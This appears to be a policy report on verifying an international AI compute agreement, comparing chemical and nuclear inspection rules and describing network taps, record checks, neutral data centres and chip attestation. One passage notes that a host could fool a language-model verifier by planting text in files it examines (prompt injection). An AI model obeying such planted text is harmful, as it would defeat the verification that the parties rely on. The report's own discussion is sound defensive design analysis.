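Each measure raises the chance that a violator passes inspection, some more than others. Suppose a hypothetical site has 20 buildings and inspectors may enter five chosen at random. If the forbidden work occupies one building, they have a 25% chance of entering it. If it occupies four, they have about a 72% chance of entering at least one. Random selection therefore works best against violations that need a lot of space, such as a large training run.

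Restricted sample analysis gives only a yes or no, much as zero-knowledge checks on nuclear warheads are meant to do, and reveals almost nothing about a factory's lawful products. But it can weaken as technology changes, because it misses weapons that are not on the treaty's lists. Bertha notes that Novichok nerve agents joined the lists in June 2020, two years after an attacker used one against Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Britain, although the treaty's general definition of a chemical weapon had always covered them. Before that date, a host could have kept Novichok on site, insisted on the restricted analysis and passed. A yes-or-no check on a compute threshold would have the same weakness if the parties let the threshold go out of date.

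An AI agreement could not copy the list unchanged. Shrouding a computer or logging it off protects a chemical plant's business records without hiding the chemicals, but in a data centre the inspectors have come to examine the computers.

Paragraph 45 directs inspectors to begin with the least intrusive procedures they consider acceptable and to go further only as needed. This spares honest hosts much of the intrusion, but a violator who passes the first procedure never faces a stricter one. Even the least intrusive procedure that inspectors accept must therefore rarely miss violations.

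Every duty in these paragraphs requires only effort. A host can do everything reasonable and still leave the inspectors unconvinced, because partial access cannot remove its real reason for secrecy. Part X then provides no further step. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it, and the team goes home to write its report.

### An inspection nobody has requested

Under paragraph 59, the inspectors' report must assess how much access and cooperation the host gave, and how far that let them do their job. The Executive Council then reviews the report and considers whether anyone has broken the treaty. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes this as a deliberate division of labour in which inspectors establish facts and governments judge them. Trapp, a chemist who advised the negotiators, finds the treaty rather vague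 about who makes the final decision on compliance. Some negotiators thought each state would decide for itself whether another had complied, while others expected the Council to decide. Trapp infers that the Council has this power because it can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority.

These procedures have never been used in a real case. When Bertha reviewed the record in 2021, no state had requested a challenge inspection in the convention's 24 years. The OPCW had run mock inspections with the help of member states, which can test whether a team reaches the site on time. They cannot show whether a suspected state would offer honest alternatives under paragraph 42, or whether the Council would hold a report of poor access against it, because a government that volunteers for an exercise has no violation to hide and little reason to fear the result.

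Governments have had occasions to use the convention's challenge procedure. Investigators confirmed the use of chemical weapons in Syria several times, but governments responded with special missions outside the procedure. According to Trapp, the attacks in Syria and in Salisbury split the OPCW's governing bodies along geopolitical lines. A challenge inspection would now report to these divided bodies.

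Bertha argues that the longer states go without a challenge inspection, the more political and media attention the first one will attract, and the more damage it will do if it ends without a clear finding. States will then hesitate to request one except in an extreme case, and the threat of inspection will stop deterring anyone. This argument suggests making early requests low-stakes and routine, so that the parties learn how the options work before a crisis depends on them. For now, a drafter who borrows Part X gets careful wording but no measured rates of false alarms, missed violations or innocent refusals.

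### Substitutes under the Additional Protocol

Nuclear inspectors have used their access rules far more than chemical inspectors have. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its older safeguards agreements concentrated on declared material, and Iraq got round them by building a secret programme. *Verification in Iran* (Hibbs and Persbo, 2015) recounts how the Additional Protocol was written in response in the 1990s to detect undeclared work. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) contains the protocol's model text and lists 144 states with a protocol in force at the end of 2025.

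Whether the host can offer a substitute for access depends on where the inspectors want to go. On the site of a declared nuclear facility, they can visit any place at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already inspecting there, and Article 5 allows no substitute. At other declared places, such as research laboratories and workshops that make centrifuge parts, a state that is "unable" to provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency without delay "through other means". Anywhere else in the country, the agency can ask only to take environmental samples such as soil, water or smears. If the state cannot allow this, it must try to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means.

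The Congressional Research Service (2017), which advises the US Congress, summarises the last of these powers as the collection of samples at any location. The summary leaves out the exception for governments that are "unable" to give access, a word the protocol does not define. A government with a missile factory at the location might say it is unable to give access when it is only unwilling. *Inspections and Monitoring*, a guide to the Iran deal, notes that the protocol sets no deadline for resolving such a dispute.

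It makes sense for nuclear inspection rules to be looser away from the reactors, because declared sites are mostly civilian and well known to inspectors, while a state's military secrets tend to lie elsewhere. With AI, the same building may hold both the declared training cluster and intelligence work. An agreement that ruled out substitutes for access at declared sites, as the protocol does, would not allow them where a host needs them most.

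Article 7 entitles the host to managed access at any of these places on request. The host may use it to stop the spread of weapons knowledge, to meet safety and security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. Unlike the chemical treaty, the article does not mention national security in general. The arrangements must still let the agency obtain "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is going on. A state can also tell the agency in advance where it expects to want managed access, which avoids an argument on the day of the inspection.

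Other articles protect the state from hasty judgement. The agency has to give its reasons for a visit in writing. If it has found an inconsistency, it has to let the state explain before it asks for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Even then, it can't draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain. Under Article 8, a state can invite the agency to check a particular location, and the agency must make every reasonable effort to do so. Ahmadzadeh favours a similar right as part of a regulation model.

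The United States and China both have additional protocols in force with the IAEA, but these are a weak precedent for AI inspections between the two countries. The IAEA's board asked for the model protocol to apply in full to states with comprehensive safeguards, but for nuclear-weapon states it asked only for the measures that each state had identified as useful and consistent with its obligations.

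### Section Q of the Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The full text of the deal is annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). Section Q of Annex I covers suspected activity at places that Iran had not declared, and adds a timetable for disputes, which the Additional Protocol lacks.

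The agency first tells Iran the basis of its concern and asks for an explanation. If the explanation does not satisfy the agency, it can request access, again giving its reasons in writing, and this request starts a 14-day period. Iran may propose "alternative means" of resolving the concern, which must let the agency verify that nothing forbidden is happening at the location. The agency must give the proposal "due and prompt consideration".

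If the two sides cannot agree within 14 days, or if they try an alternative and it does not resolve the doubt, the Joint Commission, in which each party has one vote, steps in. It has seven days to advise on what Iran must do, by consensus or by at least five votes out of eight. Iran then has three days to do it, so the whole process can take up to 24 days.

The voting rule mattered as much as the timetable. No member, including Iran, had a veto. The Wisconsin Project's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* points out that even together, Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision unless a Western member joined them.

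Readers disagreed about how binding the decision was. To Hibbs and Persbo, the fact that the Commission would only "advise" on the "necessary means" suggested that the powers would not themselves decide what Iran had to do. The Wisconsin Project called the outcome a ruling. The end of paragraph 78 supports the stronger reading, because it says that Iran "would implement the necessary means" within the three days, even if the Commission only advises on them. But the necessary means need not include a visit, since a majority could settle for more documents.

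### Twenty-four days or fifty-four

Critics in Washington, who had wanted "anytime, anywhere" inspections, attacked the delay. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors' Access to Suspicious Sites* put the delay at 54 days. If Iran ignored the Commission's advice on day 24, the case would spend another 30 days in the deal's general dispute procedure before reaching the Security Council, where Iran would risk the return of sanctions.

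Iran could keep inspectors out for 24 days while obeying the deal. During the extra 30 days, it would be in breach but not yet facing a penalty. Other counts are longer. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* gives the dispute procedure 35 days, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that UN sanctions could return in as few as 65 days after a party started it, or 89 days including the first 24. Because the penalty for refusing access might come three months late, a violator would give it less weight.

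Section Q also sets no time limit on the exchange of explanations before the agency requests access, which is why *Inspections and Monitoring* calls the procedure "24-day (plus)". The agency could end the exchange, if it were willing to, by deciding that Iran's answers were inadequate.

The defenders replied that a delay matters only if the evidence disappears. According to Hibbs and Persbo, 24 days would not erase the traces of nuclear material, and sensitive sampling would very probably find uranium that Iran had handled in any quantity, provided the agency knew where to look. Two earlier cases had different results. In 2003 Iran had more than six months to clean the Kalaye Electric Company, a centrifuge workshop, before it let the agency take samples, and the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. In 2004 it bulldozed a site at Lavisan-Shian, where inspectors suspected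 work on centrifuges and weapons, and put a garden and a playground there, and inspectors found no nuclear traces.

The two sides largely agreed on the physics but differed about which violation to worry about most. Hibbs and Persbo accepted that weapons research without nuclear material would be harder to detect, and the Bipartisan Policy Center thought such research was the most likely use of a secret site. Hibbs and Persbo also accepted that Iran might remove a few clean centrifuges without leaving anything to sample, although intelligence agencies might notice the hurried removal. A finished training run resembles Lavisan-Shian more than Kalaye, since computation leaves no particles in the walls and a host can delete ordinary logs in an afternoon.

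Some of the critics' less-noticed objections are more useful to a drafter. The Bipartisan Policy Center complained that the agency had to reveal its evidence to Iran before it could enter. Intelligence services that feared for their sources might then tell the agency nothing. *Inspections and Monitoring*, which is more favorable to the deal, also expected that governments would sometimes withhold what they knew. The verifier therefore has secrets to protect too, and requiring it to give full reasons for every question will reduce the number of questions it asks.

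The Bipartisan Policy Center also objected that the only remedy for a refusal was the return of all UN sanctions, which would in effect end the deal. Inspectors with a vague lead on one shed would not risk that. Too high a penalty can therefore stop the verifier from asking a question whose answer might force it to end the agreement, as well as driving violators towards the weakest check. An intermediate penalty, such as the loss of some trade benefit, would be easier to use.

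Even so, Section Q improved on the earlier rules. Under Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement, the agency could seek a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but *Inspections and Monitoring* notes that the rules contained no deadline for action and no stated penalty. Unlimited inspections were never an option, and Hibbs and Persbo agree with the American officials who said that only a military occupation makes them possible.

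### What became of the deal

According to the entry on *United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the United States left the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA was still certifying Iran's compliance. A year later, Iran announced that it would stop observing parts of the agreement. In early July 2025 it suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Britain, France and Germany then started the process for restoring UN sanctions, which returned that September over the objections of Russia and China. Iran's Additional Protocol, signed in 2003, was still not in force at the end of 2025.

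The American exit shows how much a voting rule depends on who the members are. Without the United States, the Commission had seven members. If the threshold stayed at five votes, the three European governments and the EU could no longer reach it without Russia, China or Iran. Iran, the suspected state, could then block a decision together with Russia and China, even though the clause had not changed.

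The general dispute procedure had one notable test, when Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 14 January 2020 in response to Iranian violations. According to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, the parties extended the 15-day first stage nine days later, then extended it indefinitely on 4 February. Extensions required consensus, so the three governments must have agreed to them, presumably because they did not want to reach the final step. Deadlines of this kind constrain a suspected state only if its accusers are willing to let them expire.

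The deal did not collapse over a request for access, so its fate says little about whether Section Q would have worked.

### Who proposes, who judges and when time runs out

| | Chemical Weapons Convention, Part X | Additional Protocol | Iran deal, Section Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes the alternative | The host, which must offer one if it gives less than full access | The host, if it is "unable" to give access | The host, which may offer one after a written request |
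| Who judges whether it suffices | The inspectors report, and the Executive Council judges | The IAEA, whose requirements the host must try to satisfy | The IAEA, then at least five of the eight parties |
| When time runs out | 108 hours after the inspectors arrive | No deadline for a dispute | 24 days after the request for access |
| What a refusal proves | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All three texts leave the proposal to the host, which knows its own secrets best and can suggest arrangements the drafters did not foresee. But a violator also knows which check it can beat, and it will propose that one. An AI agreement could limit this risk by fixing most of the options in advance, with missed-violation rates that both sides have examined, and adding a clause like paragraph 42 for the unusual site that none of them suits. The verifier would need the right to reject any proposal made under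 that clause. The rule that an alternative perimeter must enclose the whole requested one also carries over, since a substitute should settle the verifier's entire question.

The chemical treaty is the best model for timing, because disputes over the boundary take place within the time limit for access and cannot extend it. Section Q is the best model for breaking a deadlock, because it lets a majority overrule the host. An AI agreement between two rival powers would have no European votes to supply that majority, so its joint secretariat would need a neutral tie-breaker or a default outcome for split votes.

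None of the texts settles what to conclude when a host refuses access. Part X requires inspectors to describe the host's cooperation but attaches no meaning to that description. The Additional Protocol forbids a conclusion before the host has had a chance to explain, and contains no guidance on what to conclude afterwards. Section Q goes furthest. The Bipartisan Policy Center complained that it placed the burden of proof on the agency, which is true of the opening stage, when the agency has to justify its suspicion. Under paragraph 78, however, the case moves to the Commission whenever the agency cannot verify the *absence* of forbidden activity. Unresolved doubt then counts against the host, whether the host is hiding a workshop or has honestly lost its records.

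That procedural rule determines who must act next, but not how likely it is that the host has cheated. Each government therefore draws its own conclusion from a refusal or a suspiciously clean site. *Inspections and Monitoring* points out that even if a search found nothing because Iran had removed the evidence, the United States could still decide that Iran was cheating and change its policy.

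## Why a compliant state would refuse an AI compute inspection, and the forms of access that answer it

The chemical and nuclear agreements let the host raise objections when inspectors ask for access. If an AI agreement fixes most of its disclosure options in advance, negotiators have to anticipate those objections. Otherwise, compliant states will refuse inspections when they have a lawful objection that none of the options addresses.

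### Lawful reasons to keep inspectors out

A host that has kept to the agreement may still have at least seven reasons to refuse a visit to the data centre whose chips worked together for eight weeks.

Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are probably the most valuable thing on site, because anyone who copies them has the model. The host will also want to protect the code and methods that produced them. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, assumes that in the worst case the verifier is a government working with its own companies to steal the weights, code and methods. The working paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI.

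The site may also hold other people's secrets. A cloud company rents its chips to customers and has usually promised to keep their data private, and military planners or intelligence analysts may use the same chips. Daley places computing clusters between missile silos, which are large and easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological agents.

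The number and location of chips can be sensitive. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report, that armed forces that depend on AI chips will not want a rival to know where all their chips are. Here both sides already know which building holds the chips, but the verifier may not know how many of them work. Daley adds that a monitor could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

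Inspections also interrupt paying work. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept monitoring only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

Domestic law might also force a government to refuse an inspection it wants to accept. The building may belong to a private company, and if the agreement has a constitutional exception like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, that company could ask a court to keep foreign inspectors out.

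An honest host may also fear a false alarm. Cankaya notes that a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and evaluation software can misjudge an unusual case. The result does not show whether a fault or cheating caused the alarm.

### Access that reassures also exposes

Most of these reasons come down to one problem, which is that letting a rival check for cheating also lets it learn other things. Coe and Vaynman (2019) turned this problem into a general theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should both prefer a deal that leaves each as strong as the race would have and saves the money. The usual explanation for the lack of such deals is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections, but is deterred by what else they would reveal.

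In their model, one state could arm secretly, while the other monitors it and can respond with an arms race or an attack. The deal must first be transparent enough to deter cheating. If we ignore the small discount on future gains, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total the deal saves the two sides, G is what a cheat gains by having the weapon instead of facing punishment, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat.

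Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 20, G is 100, k is 2 and λ is 10%. The temptation is then 8, and monitoring must catch at least a third of unfinished efforts. If violators could work faster and λ were 20%, monitoring would have to catch 87.5% of unfinished efforts, so the verifier would need to see more.

The deal must also be safe for the inspected state. The more the monitoring state learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. If no level of monitoring does both, no deal is possible, even if both sides want one. If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, even when the temptation to cheat was very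 strong.

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst when the forbidden item is small, quick to make or similar to civilian equipment, and when it is kept near unrelated secrets. A large cluster of chips is easy to find, but its lawful and unlawful uses look alike, and the machines that run them also hold secrets.

Coe and Vaynman's case of Iraq shows how a refusal can mislead a verifier. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, yet it kept obstructing UN inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or his Special Security Office. That office hid the weapons programmes, so inspectors needed to see it, but it also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. Senior officials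 in Washington wrongly took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between openness and security, though that is hard to prove.

A state may also refuse because it is weaker than it looks. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections because some stocks of war material had fallen to a dangerously low level, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. A government with fewer working chips than its rivals suppose could refuse inspections for similar reasons.

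The encouraging case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. In the first round of talks, the United States asked for inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round, American negotiators asked for access to only one missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type but reveal nothing about the design of other missiles. They knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations from this system, but they accepted it because it caught enough and exposed far less than "anytime anywhere" inspections would have.

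Coe and Vaynman chose three settings that differ in period and type of weapon. The arms races in these settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases are important, but they do not show that other failed negotiations broke down for the same reason. Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification Daley draws on, puts more weight on domestic politics, because opponents of an agreement can present any remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify it. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic quarrels are so bitter only because the conflict between openness and security is severe. If Gallagher is right, better options will win fewer signatures than the theory predicts, since opponents can keep raising the standard.

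### Separating the answer from the secret

Daley wants any AI monitor to separate the evidence of compliance from the secrets around it, as the INF sensor did. He calls this filterability. It requires that the host be able to check for itself what the verifier collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on a promise that inspectors will ignore what they were not meant to see.

Even narrow answers can reveal sensitive information if the verifier asks often enough. A series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and gaps in the series could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival can combine the reports with satellite images, scientific publications, and data on power use and hiring. It can also store the reports and analyse them again in a few years with better AI.

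The secrecy a state loses by choosing an option, c in the earlier model, therefore rises with the number of questions the verifier asks and with whatever else the verifier knows. Daley wants a technical body to test how much each method leaks under repeated questions, and he wants limits on how long anyone may keep the results. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six small verification tasks, but that whether any of this would work against a hostile state "remains conjecture".

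He also describes a vicious circle in which the host, fearing spying, restricts what it provides, which leaves the verifier less certain and leads it to ask for more. A menu could slow this down if the parties agree in advance that completing an option settles the question for that site and those weeks.

### Full access

Even with full access to the building, inspectors could not tell the secretariat what the chips computed last month, because the racks, cables and cooling pipes do not show it.

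According to Harack and colleagues, inspectors on foot could confirm the layout of the building, the stock of chips and the connections between them. That would tell the verifier whether the site matches its declaration and whether enough chips were wired together for a large run. But nobody can verify the whole structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it. Cankaya describes researchers who built a hidden flaw into a chip by altering only the trace impurities in the silicon, with no change to the layout. Inspectors therefore cannot be sure that the data a chip reports about itself is accurate.

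Harack and colleagues argue that an inspector using only human senses on such a visit is very unlikely to pick up highly sensitive information, because almost everything in view is what the inspector came to check. This is a fair point about model weights, which nobody can learn by looking at a rack. It is less reassuring about the number of chips, which is in plain view and may itself be what the state wants to keep secret.

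Interviewing staff could also help inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective and note their strong precedent. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful when the stakes are high, because a violating state could keep inspectors away from anyone who saw the forbidden work, or employ only people it trusts to keep quiet. A reassuring interview is therefore weak evidence of compliance, though a damaging one may be strong evidence of a violation.

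To learn about the eight weeks, inspectors need records, including job logs, training code, saved copies of the models and some of the training data. Sharing these records puts the host's most valuable secrets at risk. Harack and colleagues observe that it is extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied data, so the host cannot undo the exposure by searching the inspectors as they leave.

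Inspectors are also scarce, and with millions of AI chips already in existence, they could not keep re-examining every one. Harack and colleagues think that teams could check a whole data centre once, then return to inspect small parts of it after maintenance, after a challenge or at random. Full access suits a host with little to hide, such as the open state in the earlier example, though customers' data would still need protection.

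### Managed access

Nuclear inspections can limit what inspectors see, for example by covering equipment or measuring the outside of an object without seeing it. Harack and colleagues say that negotiators would still have to devise equivalents for AI hardware. The chemical treaty's measures suggest what these might look like, though nobody has tried the adaptation described below.

The host could cover the halls that the secretariat's records do not implicate, along with screens, customer labels and anything that identifies a military user, but not the racks under suspicion. If the host covered any other rack, inspectors could still measure the power and network cables running into it to set an upper limit on the number of chips underneath.

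Under random selection, the host would declare the contents of every rack and then open the ones inspectors choose. A rack opened today holds no trace of a run that ended a month ago, so to check past use, inspectors should choose chips and hours at random and ask for the matching records.

Those records expose the secrets again, so the third measure, yes-or-no analysis, matters most. Nuclear researchers have built machines that do this. Cankaya describes one called CIVET, which analyses radiation readings from a warhead and reports to inspectors only whether the warhead passes. Its hardware is simple and open to inspection by both sides, who wrote the software together. A data-centre version would read the job records and report only whether the largest run was above the threshold.

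An AI system could do the reading. In a scheme called Agentic Witnessing, which Cankaya cites, a language model examines private files and can return only one of four answers: true, false, unsure or error. However, a host could trick the model by planting text in the files, a technique known as prompt injection. The scheme relies on protected areas of a chip to assure the host that nobody has tampered with the model.

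A verifier could also avoid the records and judge from outside signs such as electricity use and temperature. Researchers have demonstrated an AI system that uses such readings to tell training from other work and estimate the size of the model. Scher and Thiergart think a well-resourced state could probably defeat this kind of check. They expect it to work better if the verifier can see the code for a while, which is what a secretive host wants to avoid.

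They are more hopeful about limiting the wiring. Training across many chips requires huge amounts of data to pass between them, whereas a chatbot's answers contain very little. If the host divides its chips into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and only slow links between groups, the groups can answer customers' questions efficiently but cannot efficiently train one large model together. Inspectors could confirm this by looking at the cables and monitoring them afterwards, without seeing any code. The method would suit a host that sells access to finished models, but not a laboratory that trains lawful models of its own. It also cannot show what happened during the eight weeks unless the limits were already in place.

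### From captured traffic to a verdict

A supervised record check lets the verifier choose which records to test without holding them. In Cankaya's design, equipment captures evidence continuously, and the parties later examine a small random sample of it. His example follows one customer's question to a chatbot. Placing that question in week five of the eight makes the design easiest to follow.

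The chips that answer the question are in a group of a few hundred, and all traffic between the group and the outside world passes through one monitored connection. A network tap on this connection copies everything, including the question, the answer, file transfers and the operators' own logins, and cannot distinguish between them. It divides the stream into batches and calculates a hash for each, a short code that will no longer match if anyone changes the data.

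Only hashes of the records leave the building. These cryptographic commitments fix what the records contained without revealing it. They travel along an optical fibre that splits in two, so both sides receive the same signal. The host recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the verifier's device has sent nothing extra. The timing could also carry a hidden message, so the tap adds no timestamp and each side records when the hash arrives.

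The host keeps the original traffic and may write a manifest, a list that matches each stretch of hashes to a piece of work. The verifier does not have to trust this list, because it can test any entry.

Months later, the secretariat asks about the eight weeks and picks some hashes at random, including the one for the batch that contains our question. The request enters an isolated room inside the data centre through an inward-only link. The host then supplies the original traffic, the manifest entry and the details needed to repeat the calculation: the model's exact weights, the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they handled at once.

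The room contains at least three small sets of computers, including one trusted by the host, one by the verifier, and one by a third party. Each set reconstructs the question and answer from the raw traffic and checks them against the hash. It then runs the model again to see whether it gets the same answer, and applies whatever test the parties have agreed on, such as whether the work was training or the use of a finished model.

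If all the verdicts match, a result leaves the room through another split fibre. The result can be as short as a list of the hashes checked if nothing is wrong, or identify the hashes of any suspicious data.

If the host cannot produce the sampled traffic, or the traffic does not match its hash, the host fails the check. If the second calculation gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the work, made a mistake in the details, or had a technical fault, so someone has to investigate. If the sets of computers disagree with each other, nothing leaves the room, and the parties investigate the disagreement. Cankaya leaves it to politicians to decide what an investigation involves.

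Checking one customer's question does not show whether the site trained a model above the threshold. That requires combining many such checks, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The host reports what its chips did in every hour, the verifier tests a sample of those reports, and the host then shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart warn that this last step is not simple for most ways of classifying the work.

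### Where the record check is weakest

The design protects secrets better than full access does, but it has gaps when inspectors need to check training. Cankaya's taps work best on chips that serve customers, because little data flows in and out of each group of chips. During training, chips exchange vast amounts of data with one another, so the monitored boundary would have to surround the whole training cluster, or the taps would have to sample much faster connections. Engineers are still testing whether that is practical.

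Repeating a calculation exactly is also difficult. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Cankaya avoids this by recording how the chips divided the work and then reproducing that order. He has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small model, but an inspection might have to repeat steps from the training of a far larger one.

The isolated room is the host's biggest worry. The verifier's computers handle real model weights there, and Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits could matter. A dishonest verifier could also make its own computers fail on purpose to leak information, since each failure stops a result and so sends one bit. The agreement would need to cap the number of these failures. But the room could be as small as three racks, which guards can watch far more closely than a whole data centre. The host also doesn't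 have to trust its rival's chips, because the parts that control the flow of data are simple pieces of glass and optics that both sides can examine.

False alarms remain a problem. Cankaya says the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but a violator can disguise cheating if the verifier excuses mismatches as faults. He wants the parties to test the system for typical errors before relying on it, and to agree on a series of further checks that always ends by attributing a mismatch to either a fault or cheating.

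Nobody has built the whole system, though many of its parts are ordinary. Stock exchanges already use network taps, and Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp the traffic of its Frankfurt exchange. But there is not yet a device that reliably strips hidden signals from network traffic and has its logic wired permanently into the hardware. The taps must also be running before the work takes place, so only a host that installed them before the eight weeks began can use this option.

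Cankaya and Daley disagree about stored evidence. Cankaya sees an advantage in keeping records for the verifier to test later with better software, because a cheat cannot predict which tricks that software will catch. Daley worries about a similar kind of later testing. Keeping the plaintext with the host removes part of the danger, but the verifier can still use increasingly capable programs to ask about old work. An agreement could limit how far back the verifier may go.

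Cankaya and Daley also differ on what an inspection should check. Cankaya thinks that checking only total training compute would not stop secret AI development, so his system captures enough to identify every piece of work and check what people use a model for. Daley's agreement covers a narrower question and serves as a warning, not a complete control. If the parties choose the narrower question, they should build the isolated room to answer only that, since every further test gives an honest host another reason to refuse.

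### A data centre that both sides verify

Harack and colleagues propose sending the records to a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. The centre would run sensitive calculations whose inputs neither side can see. The host's own site produces cryptographic commitments while it works, using either security features already present in some AI chips or network equipment like Cankaya's taps. The host later sends the encrypted records to the neutral centre, which checks that they match the commitments and tests whether the work followed the rules. The verifier can bring its own secret tests, so the host cannot prepare for them.

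The main difference from Cankaya's design is that the records leave the host's building. Cankaya insists that confidential data should stay on site even when encrypted, although he lists the choice between many small rooms and a few shared ones as an open question. A room in every data centre creates more places where the verifier's computers could leak data. A shared centre is one place to guard, but a single break-in would expose the secrets of several sites and states.

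The centre is also a physical version of the third-party monitor that Coe and Vaynman discuss. An inspector who reports only whether a state has complied would in principle remove the conflict between openness and security, but only if both sides believe that the inspector is impartial and that no spy has got in. Iraq had good reason to doubt this. With a neutral centre, both sides must believe the same of the building, its suppliers and its guards. If the centre stood in one party's territory, that party could seize it when relations broke down.

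Harack and colleagues say this kind of system could be ready within a few years if governments make a serious effort. They think the network equipment might take only months to develop but admit that its cost and difficulty at scale are unknown. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order" and want work on it to start early. These opinions are not fully independent, since Scher is also an author of the Oxford report and Cankaya thanks him for comments.

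### What physical access can replace

Most of these techniques are unfinished, but Scher and Thiergart argue that closer physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. Their clearest example is locating chips. A chip could in theory prove its location by responding to signals from servers around the world, but this needs new hardware and strong protection for the secret key inside each chip. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed.

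The claim is convincing for counting and wiring. It is weaker for the question about the eight weeks, because people cannot see past computation, and repeating it in private requires trusted machines that do not yet exist. Without those machines, an inspector would have to read the records, which makes the answer more certain but exposes more information. Coe and Vaynman say this tradeoff has ended many negotiations.

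Some options that seem to avoid physical access still depend on it. Cankaya's system needs guards or cameras, continuous monitoring of everyone who enters, and inspections to confirm that the taps are in the right place. The neutral data centre also needs inspections of the host's hardware. A government that cannot let foreigners into the building at all would therefore refuse every option described so far. Because these refusals share a cause, adding more options of the same kind would hardly reduce the innocent refusal rate. Installing the equipment early, at a calm time and with inspectors whom both sides have approved, helps because later questions then need no new visit. Harack and colleagues also advise states not to put AI chips beside sensitive military equipment.

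Some reasons for refusing remain whatever form of access is offered. Any check that accounts for all the chips on a site reveals roughly how many there are, at least to the secretariat. No form of access creates a legal right to enter private property, so each state would have to pass a law before the agreement took effect, perhaps making consent to inspection a condition of running a large cluster. Any check can also raise a false alarm, and how much an honest host fears one depends on how often they happen and what follows.

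The table shows how well each form of access answers each reason for refusing an inspection. The ratings are judgements based on how the designs should work, since nobody has tested the designs on a suspicious state.

| Reason to refuse | Full access | Managed access | Supervised record check | Jointly verified data centre | Does any option answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training methods | Exposed | Protected until inspectors need the records | Mostly protected | Mostly protected, but encrypted data leaves the site | Mostly |
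| Customer data | Exposed | Protected until inspectors need the records | Mostly protected | Mostly protected, but encrypted data leaves the site | Mostly |
| Military or intelligence work on the same chips | Exposed | Partly protected by covers and fixed routes | Partly protected, since a sample may include it | Partly protected, since a sample may include it | Partly |
| Size and location of the chip stock | Exposed | Count still needed | Count still needed | Count still needed | No |
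| Disruption | High | Moderate | Low once the taps are in place | Low once the equipment is in place | Mostly |
| Legal limits on entering private property | Entry needed | Entry needed | Entry needed to install and guard equipment | Entry needed to inspect the host's hardware | No |
| Fear of a false alarm | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains | No |

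## Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs as options

Every form of access described so far brings foreign inspectors into the data centre, even if only to install and guard equipment. A government that wants to minimize these visits might prefer a signed report from the chips (attestation) or a zero-knowledge proof about the records from the eight weeks. Neither is yet enough to answer the verifier's full question, though parts of both already work.

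### What a chip measures and signs

Attestation begins when a chip powers on. The chip calculates a hash, called a measurement, of its first piece of software before running it. That software then measures the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. A feature called secure boot stops the chip from running any system software that lacks an approved signature.

The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip signs its measurements together with that number, using a private key that the chip's owner cannot read. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the agreed software. Because the number is new each time, the host cannot reuse an old report.

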